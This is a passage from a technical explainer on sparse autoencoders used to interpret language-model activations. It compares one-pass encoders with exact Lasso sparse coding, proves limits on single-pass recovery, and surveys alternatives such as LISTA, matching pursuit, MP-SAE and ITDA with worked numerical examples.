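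Suppose features 1 and 2 always occur together in the training data, each with strength 1, and feature 3 always occurs alone. The formula then gives latents 1 and 2 the same row, (0.38, 0.51), and gives latent 3 the row (0.38, −1.15). Feature 4 is orthogonal to the rest and can be left out. The table shows this encoder's coefficients for d1, d2 and d3, next to the exact ones for λ = 0.1.

| Features present | Fitted encoder | Exact Lasso code |
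|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, as in training | (1, 1, 0) | (0.94, 0.94, 0) |
| 3 alone, as in training | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.9) |
| 1 alone, new | (0.38, 0.38, 0.38) | (0.9, 0, 0) |

The encoder is perfect on the training data and beats the Lasso there, because the Lasso shrinks the coefficients. When only feature 1 is active, though, the encoder returns the same value for all three latents. Adding a bias would allow other encoders that fit the training data equally well, but the data wouldn't favour one that also handles that case. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the same kind of failure in trained SAEs on synthetic data, where the SAEs did worse on combinations of features that were missing from training. FISTA with the true dictionary doesn't depend on training data, and it recovered the codes almost perfectly.

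Overlap also makes the exact code harder to imitate, because small changes in the activation can change the code a lot. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) gives a bound on this sensitivity that grows with the overlap between active and inactive atoms and with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of D_SᵀD_S. For d1 and d2 that eigenvalue is 0.2, compared with 1 for orthogonal atoms. In the paper's test with an expected overlap of 0.9 between atoms, more than 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs stopped activating. That overlap is extreme, and the test omitted the auxiliary losses that normally keep latents active, so the result shows only that high overlap can make training fail.

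### How far the encoder and decoder directions differ

Trained encoder rows do tilt away from their atoms in real SAEs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between each latent's encoder row and its atom in two public collections of SAEs. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-9B, the cosine averaged about 0.8 in most layers, an angle of 37 degrees, and about 0.55 in early layers. The cosine was lower in Llama Scope's SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives angles of 24 to 50 degrees.

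The cause is harder to establish. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 for one of its SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. The cosine was lower for latents whose atoms lay close to another atom, as expected if the rows tilt to avoid interference. But the correlation was weak, so the distance to the nearest atom explains only a small part of the variation. This is unsurprising, since in the formula above a row depends on all the overlapping atoms and on how often each is active.

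*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* attributes encoder directions mainly to the demands of sparsity rather than to meaning, and recommends comparing latents by their atoms. This makes sense for finding duplicates, because two nearly identical atoms can have quite different encoder rows. But the rows can still be meaningful. Liu and Deng compared the encoder rows in Llama-3.1-8B with the model's input-token embeddings and found that, in the early layers, a very high share matched a coherent group of tokens. Atoms in those layers almost never matched a coherent group of output tokens, but over half did in the final layer. Llama uses different matrices for input and output tokens, which explains some of this contrast. Still, a label based only on a latent's atom describes what the latent adds to the reconstruction, and may be a poor guide to the inputs that activate it.

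### Selection rules as projections

The selection rule then turns the vector of scores, v, into coefficients. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common rules are projections, meaning that each returns the point in some set that is closest to v. For ReLU, the set is all non-negative vectors, and for TopK, it is the non-negative vectors with at most k nonzero entries. Setting a positive score to zero adds its square to the squared distance, so the closest vector in the TopK set keeps the k largest scores.

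In their scheme, JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function rather than a single projection. Zhu and colleagues derive it as a single operation from a penalty of λ on each nonzero coefficient. Keeping a score vⱼ adds λ to the objective and dropping it adds ½vⱼ², so the rule keeps scores above √(2λ). The coefficient therefore jumps from zero to √(2λ) at the threshold, which affects attribution between layers.

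All three rules measure distance between scores and coefficients, whereas the Lasso measures it between the activation and its reconstruction. If the encoder rows are the atoms, so that v = Dᵀy, the two squared distances are:

½‖y − Dh‖² = ½‖y‖² − h·v + ½hᵀDᵀDh

½‖v − h‖² = ½‖v‖² − h·v + ½hᵀh

The first terms don't depend on h and the second terms are equal, so the only difference that matters is that the encoder has the identity matrix in place of DᵀD. The encoder therefore solves a sparse coding problem exactly, but for a dictionary in which no two atoms overlap.

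### What each rule assumes about the features

Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active when its score exceeds a cutoff, so it is active on a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. It can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. TopK compares scores with each other, so without biases its latents are active in wedge-shaped regions that spread out from the origin, and concepts must differ in angle. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that the activations for which TopK keeps a given set of latents satisfy one linear inequality for each pair of a kept and a dropped latent. With k = 32 and 16,384 latents, there are 523,264 inequalities. TopK also uses the same k for every activation, so it fits best when all concepts need the same number of latents.

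Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial data. In one experiment, they placed six clusters of points around the origin of a plane, 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so every half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains an outer one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had no latent that picked out an inner cluster well, and TopK also did poorly. In another experiment, the clusters varied along 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK poorly reconstructed those with more dimensions than k. SpaDE, an SAE they designed for such data, scores latents by their distance to the activation and did well in both experiments.

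These clusters are not sums of feature directions, so the results don't carry over directly to the linear representation hypothesis. But overlap between feature directions creates the same obstacle for sums. In the four-atom dictionary, feature 1 at strength 0.7 gives the activation 0.7 d1, which equals 0.44 d2 + 0.44 d3. This point lies inside the triangle with corners at the origin, d2 and d3. Any half-space that contains it must also contain at least one corner, so a ReLU latent that responds to this activation also responds to feature 2 alone, feature 3 alone, or an activation of zero. The Lasso with λ = 0.1 selects the right atom in all three single-feature cases.

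TopK with k = 1 and the atoms as rows also selects the right atom each time, because it compares the scores. But under TopK every latent competes for the same k places, whether or not the atoms overlap, whereas in the Lasso an active atom affects only the atoms it overlaps with. That is why, with k = 3, d4 lost its place to d2 and d3 even though it is orthogonal to both.

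## Can a one-pass encoder ever match the exact code?

A one-pass encoder can match the exact code for some dictionaries. When all atoms are orthogonal, soft-thresholding gives the exact code, and a ReLU encoder computes it in one step. With more atoms than dimensions, one pass generally can't match the exact code, and O'Neill and colleagues (ICML 2025) show why with a theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

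Suppose N features share M < N dimensions, and any code with up to k ≥ 2 active features can occur. Suppose also that the dictionary D has the restricted isometry property, so different sparse codes give different activations. By the theorem, an encoder made of a linear map and a selection rule must get some of these codes wrong. The amortisation gap here refers to error in recovering the true code, not to a gap in the objective.

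The encoder computes its scores as WDh, where h is the true code. Let G = WD. Entry Gᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the score of latent i. The proof needs only codes with one or two active features:

1. Feature i occurs alone with strength a. Latent i must return a, so Gᵢᵢ = 1.
2. Feature i occurs with strength a, together with feature j at strength b. Latent i must still return a, but its score is now a + Gᵢⱼb, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
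3. Step 2 applies to every pair, so G must be the N-by-N identity matrix, which has rank N. But G is a product that passes through M dimensions, so its rank is at most M. This is a contradiction.

The four-atom dictionary from earlier can't illustrate this, because some of its two-feature codes produce the same activation and no method could tell them apart. Five atoms in four dimensions can:

a1 = (1, 0, 0, 0), a2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), a3 = (0, 0, 1, 0), a4 = (0, 0, 0, 1), a5 = (½, ½, ½, ½)

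Any four of these are linearly independent, so codes with two active features are unique. The proof requires latent 1 to score 1 on a1 and 0 on a2, a3 and a4, which fixes its row as (1, 0, 0, 0). That row scores ½ on a5, so when features 1 and 5 both occur with strength 1, latent 1 returns 1.5 instead of 1. For every non-negative code with one or two active features, however, the support condition from the section on the exact code holds, so the Lasso finds the right atoms once λ is small enough.

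### Bias, JumpReLU and TopK

The theorem covers an encoder without a bias, and its proof uses ReLU. O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to encoders with a bias, and adding one made no significant difference to their SAEs. The extension is easy to check. With a bias cᵢ, step 1 becomes Gᵢᵢa + cᵢ = a. If the strength a can vary, this forces Gᵢᵢ = 1 and cᵢ = 0, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If every feature always has the same strength, the bias can be nonzero, but the pairs still force Gᵢⱼ = 0. Each latent's score must also differ depending on whether its feature is present, so the diagonal of G has no zeros and G again has rank N.

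The proof also covers JumpReLU and TopK, because it uses only the coefficients of latents that should be active, and both rules pass those scores on unchanged. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes JumpReLU as "a hard thresholded identity" for this reason. The rules differ in which scores they remove, but the proof does not depend on this. Giving each latent its own scale would not help, because a diagonal matrix with nonzero entries also has rank N.

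The condition k ≥ 2 matters. If only one feature is ever active, a TopK encoder with k = 1 and the dictionary atoms as its rows recovers every non-negative code exactly, because each atom has a larger inner product with itself than with any other atom.

For the five atoms, no choice of weights, bias and threshold lets a one-pass encoder activate the right latents on every code, even if their coefficients are allowed to be wrong. Feature 5 alone, with strength 1, gives the activation (½, ½, ½, ½). This is the midpoint of (1, 1, 0, 0), which features 1 and 2 produce, and (0, 0, 1, 1), which features 3 and 4 produce. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends. If latent 5 stays below its cutoff at both ends, where feature 5 is absent, it also stays below it at the midpoint, where feature 5 is present.

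TopK has no fixed cutoff, so this argument doesn't apply to it, but a similar one does. Take k = 2 and compare latents 2 and 5 on six codes:

| Codes | Latent that must score higher | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 5 (strength 1) with feature 1, 3 or 4 (strength ½) | 5 | (⅔, ½, ⅔, ⅔) |
| Feature 2 (strength ½) with feature 1, 3 or 4 (strength 2) | 2 | (⅔, ½, ⅔, ⅔) |

Because the two averages are equal, latent 5 cannot both score higher than latent 2 on all three codes in the first row and score lower on all three in the second.

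### Matching the Lasso code instead

The argument so far concerns the true code, while the Lasso code h* has shrunken coefficients. A similar argument shows when an encoder can reproduce h*. For some activations y, such as strong multiples of dᵢ, the Lasso selects only atom i, and its coefficient is dᵢ·y − λ. To match this, the encoder must use dᵢ as row i and −λ as that row's bias. For other activations, the Lasso selects atom i along with others, and the row that gives atom i's coefficient is orthogonal to the other active atoms. The encoder has the same row i in both cases, so it matches h* everywhere only if dᵢ is orthogonal to every atom that the Lasso ever selects with it.

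A dictionary can meet this condition with more atoms than dimensions. One example is the M axis directions and their opposites, which make 2M atoms. The non-negative Lasso solution never uses both an atom and its opposite, and all other pairs are orthogonal, so one ReLU pass returns h* for every activation. The theorem does not cover this dictionary because an atom and its opposite cancel when equally active, so codes are not unique.

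### Why earlier results look more favourable

Several papers before 2025 proved that one pass can recover sparse codes under certain assumptions. According to *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016), Makhzani and Frey (2013) analysed when a linear encoder finds the support. The 2016 paper extends the question to encoders with a bias and a nonlinear function. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017), by Rangamani and colleagues, shows that one ReLU layer finds the support with high probability if the dictionary has low coherence and the codes are random, with nonzero coefficients between fixed limits. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018), by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, gives a similar result for encoders whose rows are only close to the atoms.

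O'Neill and colleagues explain why these proofs are compatible with theirs. The earlier papers assume that codes come from a random distribution and allow a small probability of failure, whereas the theorem requires success on every code, including adversarial ones. They also start with encoder rows near the true atoms and allow approximate recovery. Finding the support is a weaker goal than finding the coefficients. Even when the support is correct, each coefficient is still off by whatever the other active features add to its score.

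The theorem also says nothing about how large the errors are. The rank limit does give some idea. For any matrix, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. If every latent scores 1 on its own atom, the off-diagonal entries of G must therefore have a root-mean-square size of at least

√((N − M) / (M(N − 1)))

which is close to 1/√M when N is much larger than M. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 1/64. When 100 features are active with strength 1, an inactive latent receives 100 such contributions. If their signs vary at random, they add up to roughly 10/64, or 0.16, which a threshold removes easily. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 100/64, or 1.56, which is more than the latent's own feature would contribute. The typical error grows with √k and the worst with k, and this difference explains most of the disagreement between the positive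 and negative results.

### When one pass finds the right support

A worst-case condition follows if the encoder's rows are the atoms and the coefficients are non-negative. Let k be the number of active features, μ the coherence, and h_min and h_max the smallest and largest active coefficients.

- An active latent's score is its own coefficient plus contributions from k − 1 other features, so it is at least h_min − (k − 1)μh_max.
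- An inactive latent's score has contributions from all k active features, so it is at most kμh_max.

Every active latent outscores every inactive one if the first bound exceeds the second, which gives

h_min > (2k − 1)μh_max

TopK with the right k then selects the correct support, and so does a threshold between the two bounds. For TopK, the condition compares coefficients within one activation. The condition is harder to meet for a fixed threshold, because h_min and h_max must then cover all inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) states more generally that a threshold works if the largest error on inactive latents is below the smallest active coefficient minus the largest error on active ones.

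The Lasso's classical condition, (2k − 1)μ < 1, is equivalent to the bound k < ½(1 + 1/μ). It doesn't depend on the ratio of the coefficients, provided λ is small enough for the weakest to survive. With μ = 0.01, it covers up to 50 active features. One pass also covers 50 when all have equal strength, but only 10 if the strongest is five times the weakest, and 5 if it is ten times the weakest. The difference arises because the Lasso accounts for a strong feature's overlap with the others, while a single pass doesn't.

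Both conditions are worst-case conditions, sufficient but not necessary. Neither method has a guarantee for two active features in the four-atom dictionary, but TopK with k = 2 still selects the right pair when features 1 and 4 are equally strong, because the scores are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. It fails when feature 4 is half as strong as feature 1.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give sharper criteria for a ReLU encoder with a bias, whose rows are the atoms and whose features are either on or off. The first is an exact, computable criterion for the sparsity at which the encoder finds every support. For random supports, they prove that the encoder succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active features is up to the order of M/log N, provided the dictionary has low coherence and covers the space nearly uniformly.

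### How many dimensions one pass needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bound the number of dimensions needed to recover features from an activation. They distinguish the linear representation hypothesis from linear accessibility, a stronger claim that people often confuse with it. Linear accessibility means that a linear map can also read each feature back from the activation. Under the hypothesis alone, L1 minimisation needs only about k log(N/k) dimensions, the standard result from compressed sensing. For linear accessibility, a linear map must recover every coefficient to within an error ε, for every k-sparse code with coefficients between −1 and 1. They prove that about k² log N dimensions are sufficient for this and about (k²/log k) log(N/k) are necessary, up to constants that depend on ε.

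The proof that k² log N dimensions suffice uses the cross-talk bound from the support condition. Random directions in that many dimensions have a coherence below ε/k, so k active features together change any score by less than ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for any encoder rows, not only the atoms. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Since G has rank at most M, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k in absolute value when M is too small. One such "bad" pair of features isn't enough to cause an error of ε, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every subset of about N/4k features. Each subset contains a bad pair, and Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some feature has at least 2k bad partners. At least k of them shift its score in the same direction, so the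 error exceeds ε when those k features are active together.

Training can't get around this bound by choosing better rows, because the bound holds for any choice of rows. Each row must be nearly orthogonal to the atoms of the other features, but it need not point along its own atom. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every row is almost orthogonal to its own atom and recovery still works, using longer vectors to compensate. Low cosines between rows and atoms in real SAEs therefore don't prove that the encoder recovers its features poorly.

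Garg and colleagues show that using ReLU to select latents does not evade the linear bound. Even if each feature is either 0 or 1, and the encoder only has to activate the right latents, a linear score with a fixed cutoff for each latent needs about as many dimensions as the linear readout, as long as k is below √N. This result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders with any bias or thresholds, but not TopK, whose cutoff changes with the input. Vompa places TopK SAEs in the linear regime as well. That seems plausible because TopK also fails on the five atoms, but the argument cited for it concerns functions applied to each score separately.

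For a million features with 100 active, these formulas give the earlier figures of about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. Both figures leave out the unknown constants. The 20,000 comes from the lower bound, while the formula for a sufficient number of dimensions gives about 138,000. The comparison shows how fast each requirement grows with k, but it doesn't establish how wide a particular model needs to be.

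Both figures also concern every possible code. For typical codes the picture is much better for the encoder. Vompa fixes a support, draws the dictionary at random, and proves that about k log N dimensions are enough for one linear pass to succeed with high probability. With the constants included, an allowed error of ½, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, the bound gives about 15,300 dimensions for the same example. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate the exact threshold as k and N/k grow. They study a single layer of threshold units reading a random dictionary, where features are on or off and the active ones are a random set. For reading out individual features with the best common threshold, their formula becomes

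M ≈ k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log N))²

or about 6,900 dimensions. Martin Wainwright's 2009 analysis of the Lasso offers a fair comparison, since it also concerns random dictionaries and typical codes. The Lasso finds the support once M exceeds about 2k log N, which is about 2,800 here.

| Method | Codes it must handle | Task | Dimensions for N = 10⁶, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 minimisation | all | exact coefficients | 920, constant omitted |
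| Linear readout, any rows (Garg and colleagues) | all | coefficients within ε | at least 20,000, constant omitted |
| ReLU or JumpReLU encoder (Garg and colleagues) | all, features on or off | support | at least 20,000, constant omitted |
| Fixed threshold, atoms as rows (Li and colleagues) | typical, features on or off | support | 6,900 |
| Lasso (Wainwright) | typical | support | 2,800 |

On typical codes with equal strengths, one pass needs about two and a half times as many dimensions as the Lasso, not a hundred times as many. A model with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two requirements, but this depends on a guess about the number of features and assumes a random dictionary, although trained dictionaries are not random. Unequal strengths would widen the difference, because cross-talk depends on the typical strength of the active features, while the encoder has to detect the weakest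 one. If the root-mean-square strength were three times the smallest, one pass would need roughly nine times as many dimensions as with equal strengths. Without noise, the Lasso's requirement would stay the same.

### Why the exact code is hard to learn

Even if a good encoder exists, training has to find it, and the sensitivity of the Lasso code to small changes in the activation makes it a bad target for a one-layer encoder. The bound that Chaudhry and colleagues give on this sensitivity is called the Hoffman constant. For a support S, its order of magnitude is

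‖D_RᵀD_S‖ / λ_min(D_SᵀD_S)

where D_R contains the inactive atoms and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The constant grows without limit as the active atoms become more alike.

Two active atoms with an inner product of μ have a Gram matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is 1 − μ, so the code can move up to 1/√(1 − μ) times as far as the activation. That factor is 2.2 for μ = 0.8, 10 for μ = 0.99 and 32 for μ = 0.999. In TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained, the two most similar atoms had an inner product of about 0.99 for Pythia-70M and 1.000 to three decimals for Llama 3.1 8B.

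When the activation changes, a ReLU encoder's code can change by at most ‖W‖ times as much, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the encoder's weight matrix W stretches any vector. The encoder therefore needs large weights to match a Lasso code that changes sharply with the activation. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends to keep weights small, so the encoder can't match such a code, and training pushes the scores of the affected latents below zero, where they receive no gradient and stay inactive. They propose adding a penalty λ₂‖h‖² on the code h to the objective, so that the exact code can change by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as much as the activation, whatever the dictionary.

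The first half of this argument is solid, but the second is less certain. When the Lasso solution is always unique, as it is for atoms in general position, the code changes steeply but continuously, although Chaudhry and colleagues call it discontinuous. Their guarantee is also loose in practice, because their setting of λ₂ = 10⁻⁴ on Llama limits the stretch factor to 35, which is more than even the pair with μ = 0.999 reaches. On Llama at an L0 of about 128, their SAE, which also adapts the L1 penalty for each latent, left fewer latents inactive than TopK (39% against 80%) but explained less of the variance (0.47 against 0.66). Neither comparison measures how far the encoder's code is from the exact one.

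The steepness also makes the exact code a less reliable reference for nearly identical atoms. When an encoder disagrees with the Lasso about two such atoms, the encoder is not necessarily wrong, because a little noise could have determined which atom the Lasso chose.

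## Which methods lie between one pass and a full solver?

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues covers only encoders that compute every score with a single linear map, so it does not apply when one latent's coefficient can change another latent's score. Several methods allow this, and most of them need more than one matrix multiplication but fewer than the hundred or more that a solver may need.

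### LISTA: a short solver with trained weights

The ISTA update from earlier sections can be rearranged so that y and the previous code appear in separate terms. For non-negative codes it reads

hₖ₊₁ = max( Wy + Qhₖ − θ, 0 ), with W = Dᵀ/L, Q = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L

The matrix Q contains the interactions between latents that a one-pass encoder lacks, and its off-diagonal entry (i, j) is −(dᵢ·dⱼ)/L. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept the ISTA update, fixed the number of steps in advance, and trained W, Q and θ by gradient descent. Their method, learned ISTA (LISTA), is a feedforward network whose layers share the same weights. With no extra steps, it is an ordinary one-pass encoder.

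Training the network requires exact codes as targets. Gregor and LeCun learned a dictionary for 10-by-10 image patches and froze it. They then solved the Lasso for each training patch and trained the network to reproduce the solution. The table gives the squared distance between the predicted and exact codes, so the amortisation gap here is the error in the code, not in the objective.

| Dictionary size | One pass, trained on exact codes | LISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 3 iterations | LISTA, 7 iterations | FISTA, 1 iteration |
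|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 21 |
| 400 atoms | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 | 22 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA on a dictionary of 100 atoms, and 35 on a dictionary of 400. The experiment stopped at seven LISTA iterations, and the larger dictionary had only four times as many atoms as dimensions, so the results give little evidence of how a deeper LISTA would perform on a language model.

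A trained network such as LISTA can beat FISTA at equal depth because it only has to work on inputs like those it trained on. ISTA and FISTA use neither the structure of the particular problem nor the distribution of the inputs (Moreau and Bruna, 2016).

Suppose the encoder rows are the atoms of the four-atom dictionary, θ is 0.1, and Q is zero except for two entries of −0.8, through which latent 1 inhibits latents 2 and 3. For the activation d1 + 0.5 d4, the one-pass code is (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4). In the next layer, latents 2 and 3 each score 0.8 − 0.72 − 0.1 = −0.02 and drop out, which leaves the exact code, (0.9, 0, 0, 0.4). They also drop out when feature 1 is stronger, because the inhibition grows with latent 1, whereas the fixed thresholds of a JumpReLU encoder failed in that case. But if feature 2 occurs alone with strength 1, this network returns (0.7, 0.34, 0, 0), while the exact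 code is (0, 0.9, 0, 0). This Q suits data in which feature 1 is common and features 2 and 3 rarely occur without it.

LISTA also lacks ISTA's guarantee that running longer always brings the objective closer to its minimum. Gregor and LeCun warn that it may not approach the exact code when run for more steps than it was trained with.

The other difficulty is the size of Q. It has one entry for every pair of atoms, so with eight times as many atoms as dimensions it is eight times as large as the encoder matrix W. Gregor and LeCun could set about 80% of Q's entries to zero while the error rose only from about 1.6 to 2.0. Fujita (2026), in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference*, says that a later variant called ALISTA performs well although it learns only the step sizes and thresholds.

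### Hidden layers and solver-made targets

A more general option is to put ordinary hidden layers between the activation and the code, without the structure of a solver. O'Neill and colleagues tested multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) as encoders, with the same linear decoder as an SAE.

Hidden layers can remove the limit that the theorem describes. The proof's five-atom example had the four axis directions a1 to a4 and a5 = (½, ½, ½, ½), and no one-pass encoder could recover all its codes with two active features. For non-negative codes of that kind, however, the answer has a simple form. At most two of the four axis atoms are active, so the smallest entry of y comes from a5 alone, and

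h₅ = 2 min(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) and hᵢ = yᵢ − h₅/2 for the other four

A ReLU network can compute a minimum, since min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0). One hidden layer takes the minimum of each of two pairs of entries and a second takes the minimum of the two results, so two hidden layers recover every such code exactly.

Training may not find a suitable network even if one exists. An MLP encoder with a hidden layer as wide as the dictionary also has about as many weights as LISTA. And it loses a convenient property of the SAE encoder, where a single direction and a cutoff describe which inputs activate a latent.

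Changing the training target is a separate choice. In *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2010) trained an encoder to predict a solver's codes, a method called predictive sparse decomposition. The objective has an extra term for the difference between the predicted and actual codes, according to an NYU project page. The simplest encoder is a linear map followed by a sigmoid and a learned scale for each output.

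Training an encoder on better targets does not enlarge the set of functions it can compute. The one-pass encoder in the table above was trained on exact codes, yet a single LISTA iteration had about half its error. Gregor and LeCun explain the one-pass encoder's error with the example of two nearly identical filters, where the solver would use one and switch off the other but a one-pass encoder activates both.

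*Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) starts FISTA from the encoder's prediction ĥ and trains the encoder on FISTA's codes. It also adds a penalty γ‖h − ĥ‖² to FISTA's objective, which keeps the codes close to the prediction. This makes the codes easier to learn but changes the problem FISTA solves. If we leave out another term in the objective, which keeps latents from collapsing, then for γ = ½ and an atom orthogonal to the others, the new solution lies halfway between the Lasso coefficient and the encoder's prediction. An encoder that matches these codes perfectly therefore need not match h*.

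### Matching pursuit and its refinements

Matching pursuit learns nothing about the inputs. It takes a dictionary and a number of steps k, and builds the code one atom at a time. As Google DeepMind describes it, each step does the following:

1. Compute the inner product of every atom with the residual, which is y at the start.
2. Choose the atom with the largest one and set its coefficient to that inner product.
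3. Subtract the atom, times its coefficient, from the residual.

The input d1 + 0.5 d4 = (1, 0, 0.5) has inner products of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 with the four atoms. Matching pursuit chooses d1 and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0, 0.5). This residual has zero inner product with d2 and d3, so matching pursuit chooses d4 next and recovers the true code, (1, 0, 0, 0.5). TopK with k = 2 would have taken d2 or d3 as its second atom, because it ranks all the scores before subtracting anything. Matching pursuit also doesn't shrink the coefficients, because it has no L1 penalty.

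It does less well when the active atoms overlap. Take y = d1 + 0.5 d2 = (1.4, 0.3, 0). The inner products are 1.4, 1.3, 0.94 and 0, so d1 gets a coefficient of 1.4, which includes the part of feature 2 that points along d1. The residual is (0, 0.3, 0), and d2 gets 0.18. (If negative coefficients are allowed, d3 ties with d2 here, at −0.18.) Both atoms are right, but the code is (1.4, 0.18, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0.5, 0, 0). More steps do not help. The non-negative version stops with an error of length 0.24 because no atom now has a positive inner product with the residual, and the signed version gives the absent feature 3 a coefficient of −0.23.

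Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by using least squares to recompute the coefficients of all the chosen atoms after each choice, which here restores 1 and 0.5. The refit keeps the residual orthogonal to every chosen atom, whereas plain matching pursuit keeps it orthogonal only to the latest one.

Least squares is hard to run efficiently on GPUs, because the usual matrix decompositions are sequential and access memory irregularly. Google DeepMind therefore used gradient pursuit, which chooses atoms in the same way but replaces the refit with one gradient step on the coefficients of the chosen atoms. The gradient needs no extra computation, because its entries are inner products from the selection step. If g is that gradient and c = Dg, the step size that lowers the error most is (c·r)/(c·c), where r is the residual. The method then sets negative coefficients to zero.

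One gradient step is a weaker correction than a refit. After gradient pursuit chooses its first atom, the residual is orthogonal to that atom, so the gradient for its coefficient is zero at the second step. The first two steps therefore match those of plain matching pursuit. On the example, gradient pursuit with k = 2 returns (1.4, 0.18, 0, 0). A third step would lower the first coefficient to 1.26, and a fourth would raise the second to 0.30.

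None of the three methods can undo a selection. Suppose features 2 and 3 occur with strengths 1 and 0.9, so that y = (1.52, 0.06, 0). Orthogonal matching pursuit selects d1, which lies between d2 and d3, then d2, and refits the coefficients to (1.44, 0.1, 0, 0). This reconstructs y exactly but uses the wrong features. The Lasso selects the same two atoms when λ is small, so this error comes from the dictionary, not from greedy selection.

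A greedy choice can also fail where the Lasso succeeds, but this takes three active atoms. Let u1 and u2 be orthogonal, let u3 have an inner product of −0.4 with each, and let their strengths be 1.4, 1.4 and 1. Their inner products with the activation are 1, 1 and −0.12. The last is negative because the contributions of u1 and u2 outweigh that of u3. Suppose the dictionary also contains an absent atom equal to 0.55 u1 + 0.55 u2 − 0.2 u3, plus a part orthogonal to all three that brings its length to one. Its inner product with the activation is 1.12, so every pursuit chooses it first. The Lasso leaves it out when λ is small, because the atom's value in the Lasso's support condition is 0.9, below the limit of 1.

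The pursuits aim for the smallest squared error with at most k atoms. In work on SAEs, Google DeepMind uses "inference-time optimisation" to mean a pursuit with a target L0, while O'Neill and colleagues use it to mean gradient descent on the Lasso objective. The two methods can give different codes for the same dictionary.

### Dictionaries trained with a pursuit

A pursuit can run on the dictionary of a finished SAE, but that dictionary was trained to work with a one-pass encoder. In 2025, Valérie Costa, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed MP-SAE, which replaces the encoder with matching pursuit during training. Each pursuit step is a TopK selection with k = 1, applied to the current residual with the atoms as encoder rows, so fifty steps form a 50-layer network whose layers all use the same D. Gradients of the final reconstruction error pass back through the residuals and coefficients to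 the atoms. The choice of atom has no useful gradient, so training adjusts only the values computed from the selected atoms, as in a TopK SAE.

This changes which dictionaries work well. A TopK SAE with two nearly identical atoms tends to activate both. In a pursuit, choosing one removes almost all of the other's inner product with the residual, so the second atom is seldom chosen later. Training can also arrange the atoms so that greedy choices work well on the data, which a pursuit on a fixed dictionary cannot do. But the coefficients are still those of matching pursuit, so overlap between atoms distorts them as in the example.

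*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, by Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), uses no gradient descent. Its dictionary consists of stored activations from the language model, scaled to length one. The algorithm starts with a few common activations, then decomposes each new one by matching pursuit (the training pseudocode uses the orthogonal version) and adds it to the dictionary if its squared reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction.

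Training takes about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs, so Leask and colleagues could build dictionaries for Llama-3.1 70B and 405B on one consumer GPU. Reconstruction was about as good as an SAE's on some models but much worse on Gemma-2.

Each ITDA atom is labelled with the prompt and token it was recorded on. But under the linear representation hypothesis, a recorded activation is itself a sum of several features. A large coefficient therefore means that the activation being decomposed resembles the one recorded at that token, without identifying which shared feature is responsible.

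### Starting the solver from the encoder's code

Semi-amortised inference computes a code with the trained encoder, then applies a few ISTA updates to it using the SAE's own dictionary. Even one update subtracts the overlap between active atoms, an interaction the encoder omits.

On d1 + 0.5 d4, the simple ReLU encoder returns (0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4). The objective for this code is 0.795, worse than the 0.625 for an empty code. A single ISTA step removes nearly all of the overshoot, changing the code to (0.41, 0.30, 0.30, 0.40) and lowering the objective to 0.152. The minimum is 0.140.

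The two absent features remain in the code, though. ISTA exchanges d2 and d3 for d1 at the same slow rate as before, and drops them only at step 79, compared with step 81 when it starts from zero. The encoder's code saves only two steps because its error lies along the direction in which the objective is almost flat. A start with the right support would help much more. From (1, 0, 0, 0.5), ISTA would bring every coefficient to within 0.001 of the exact code in eight steps.

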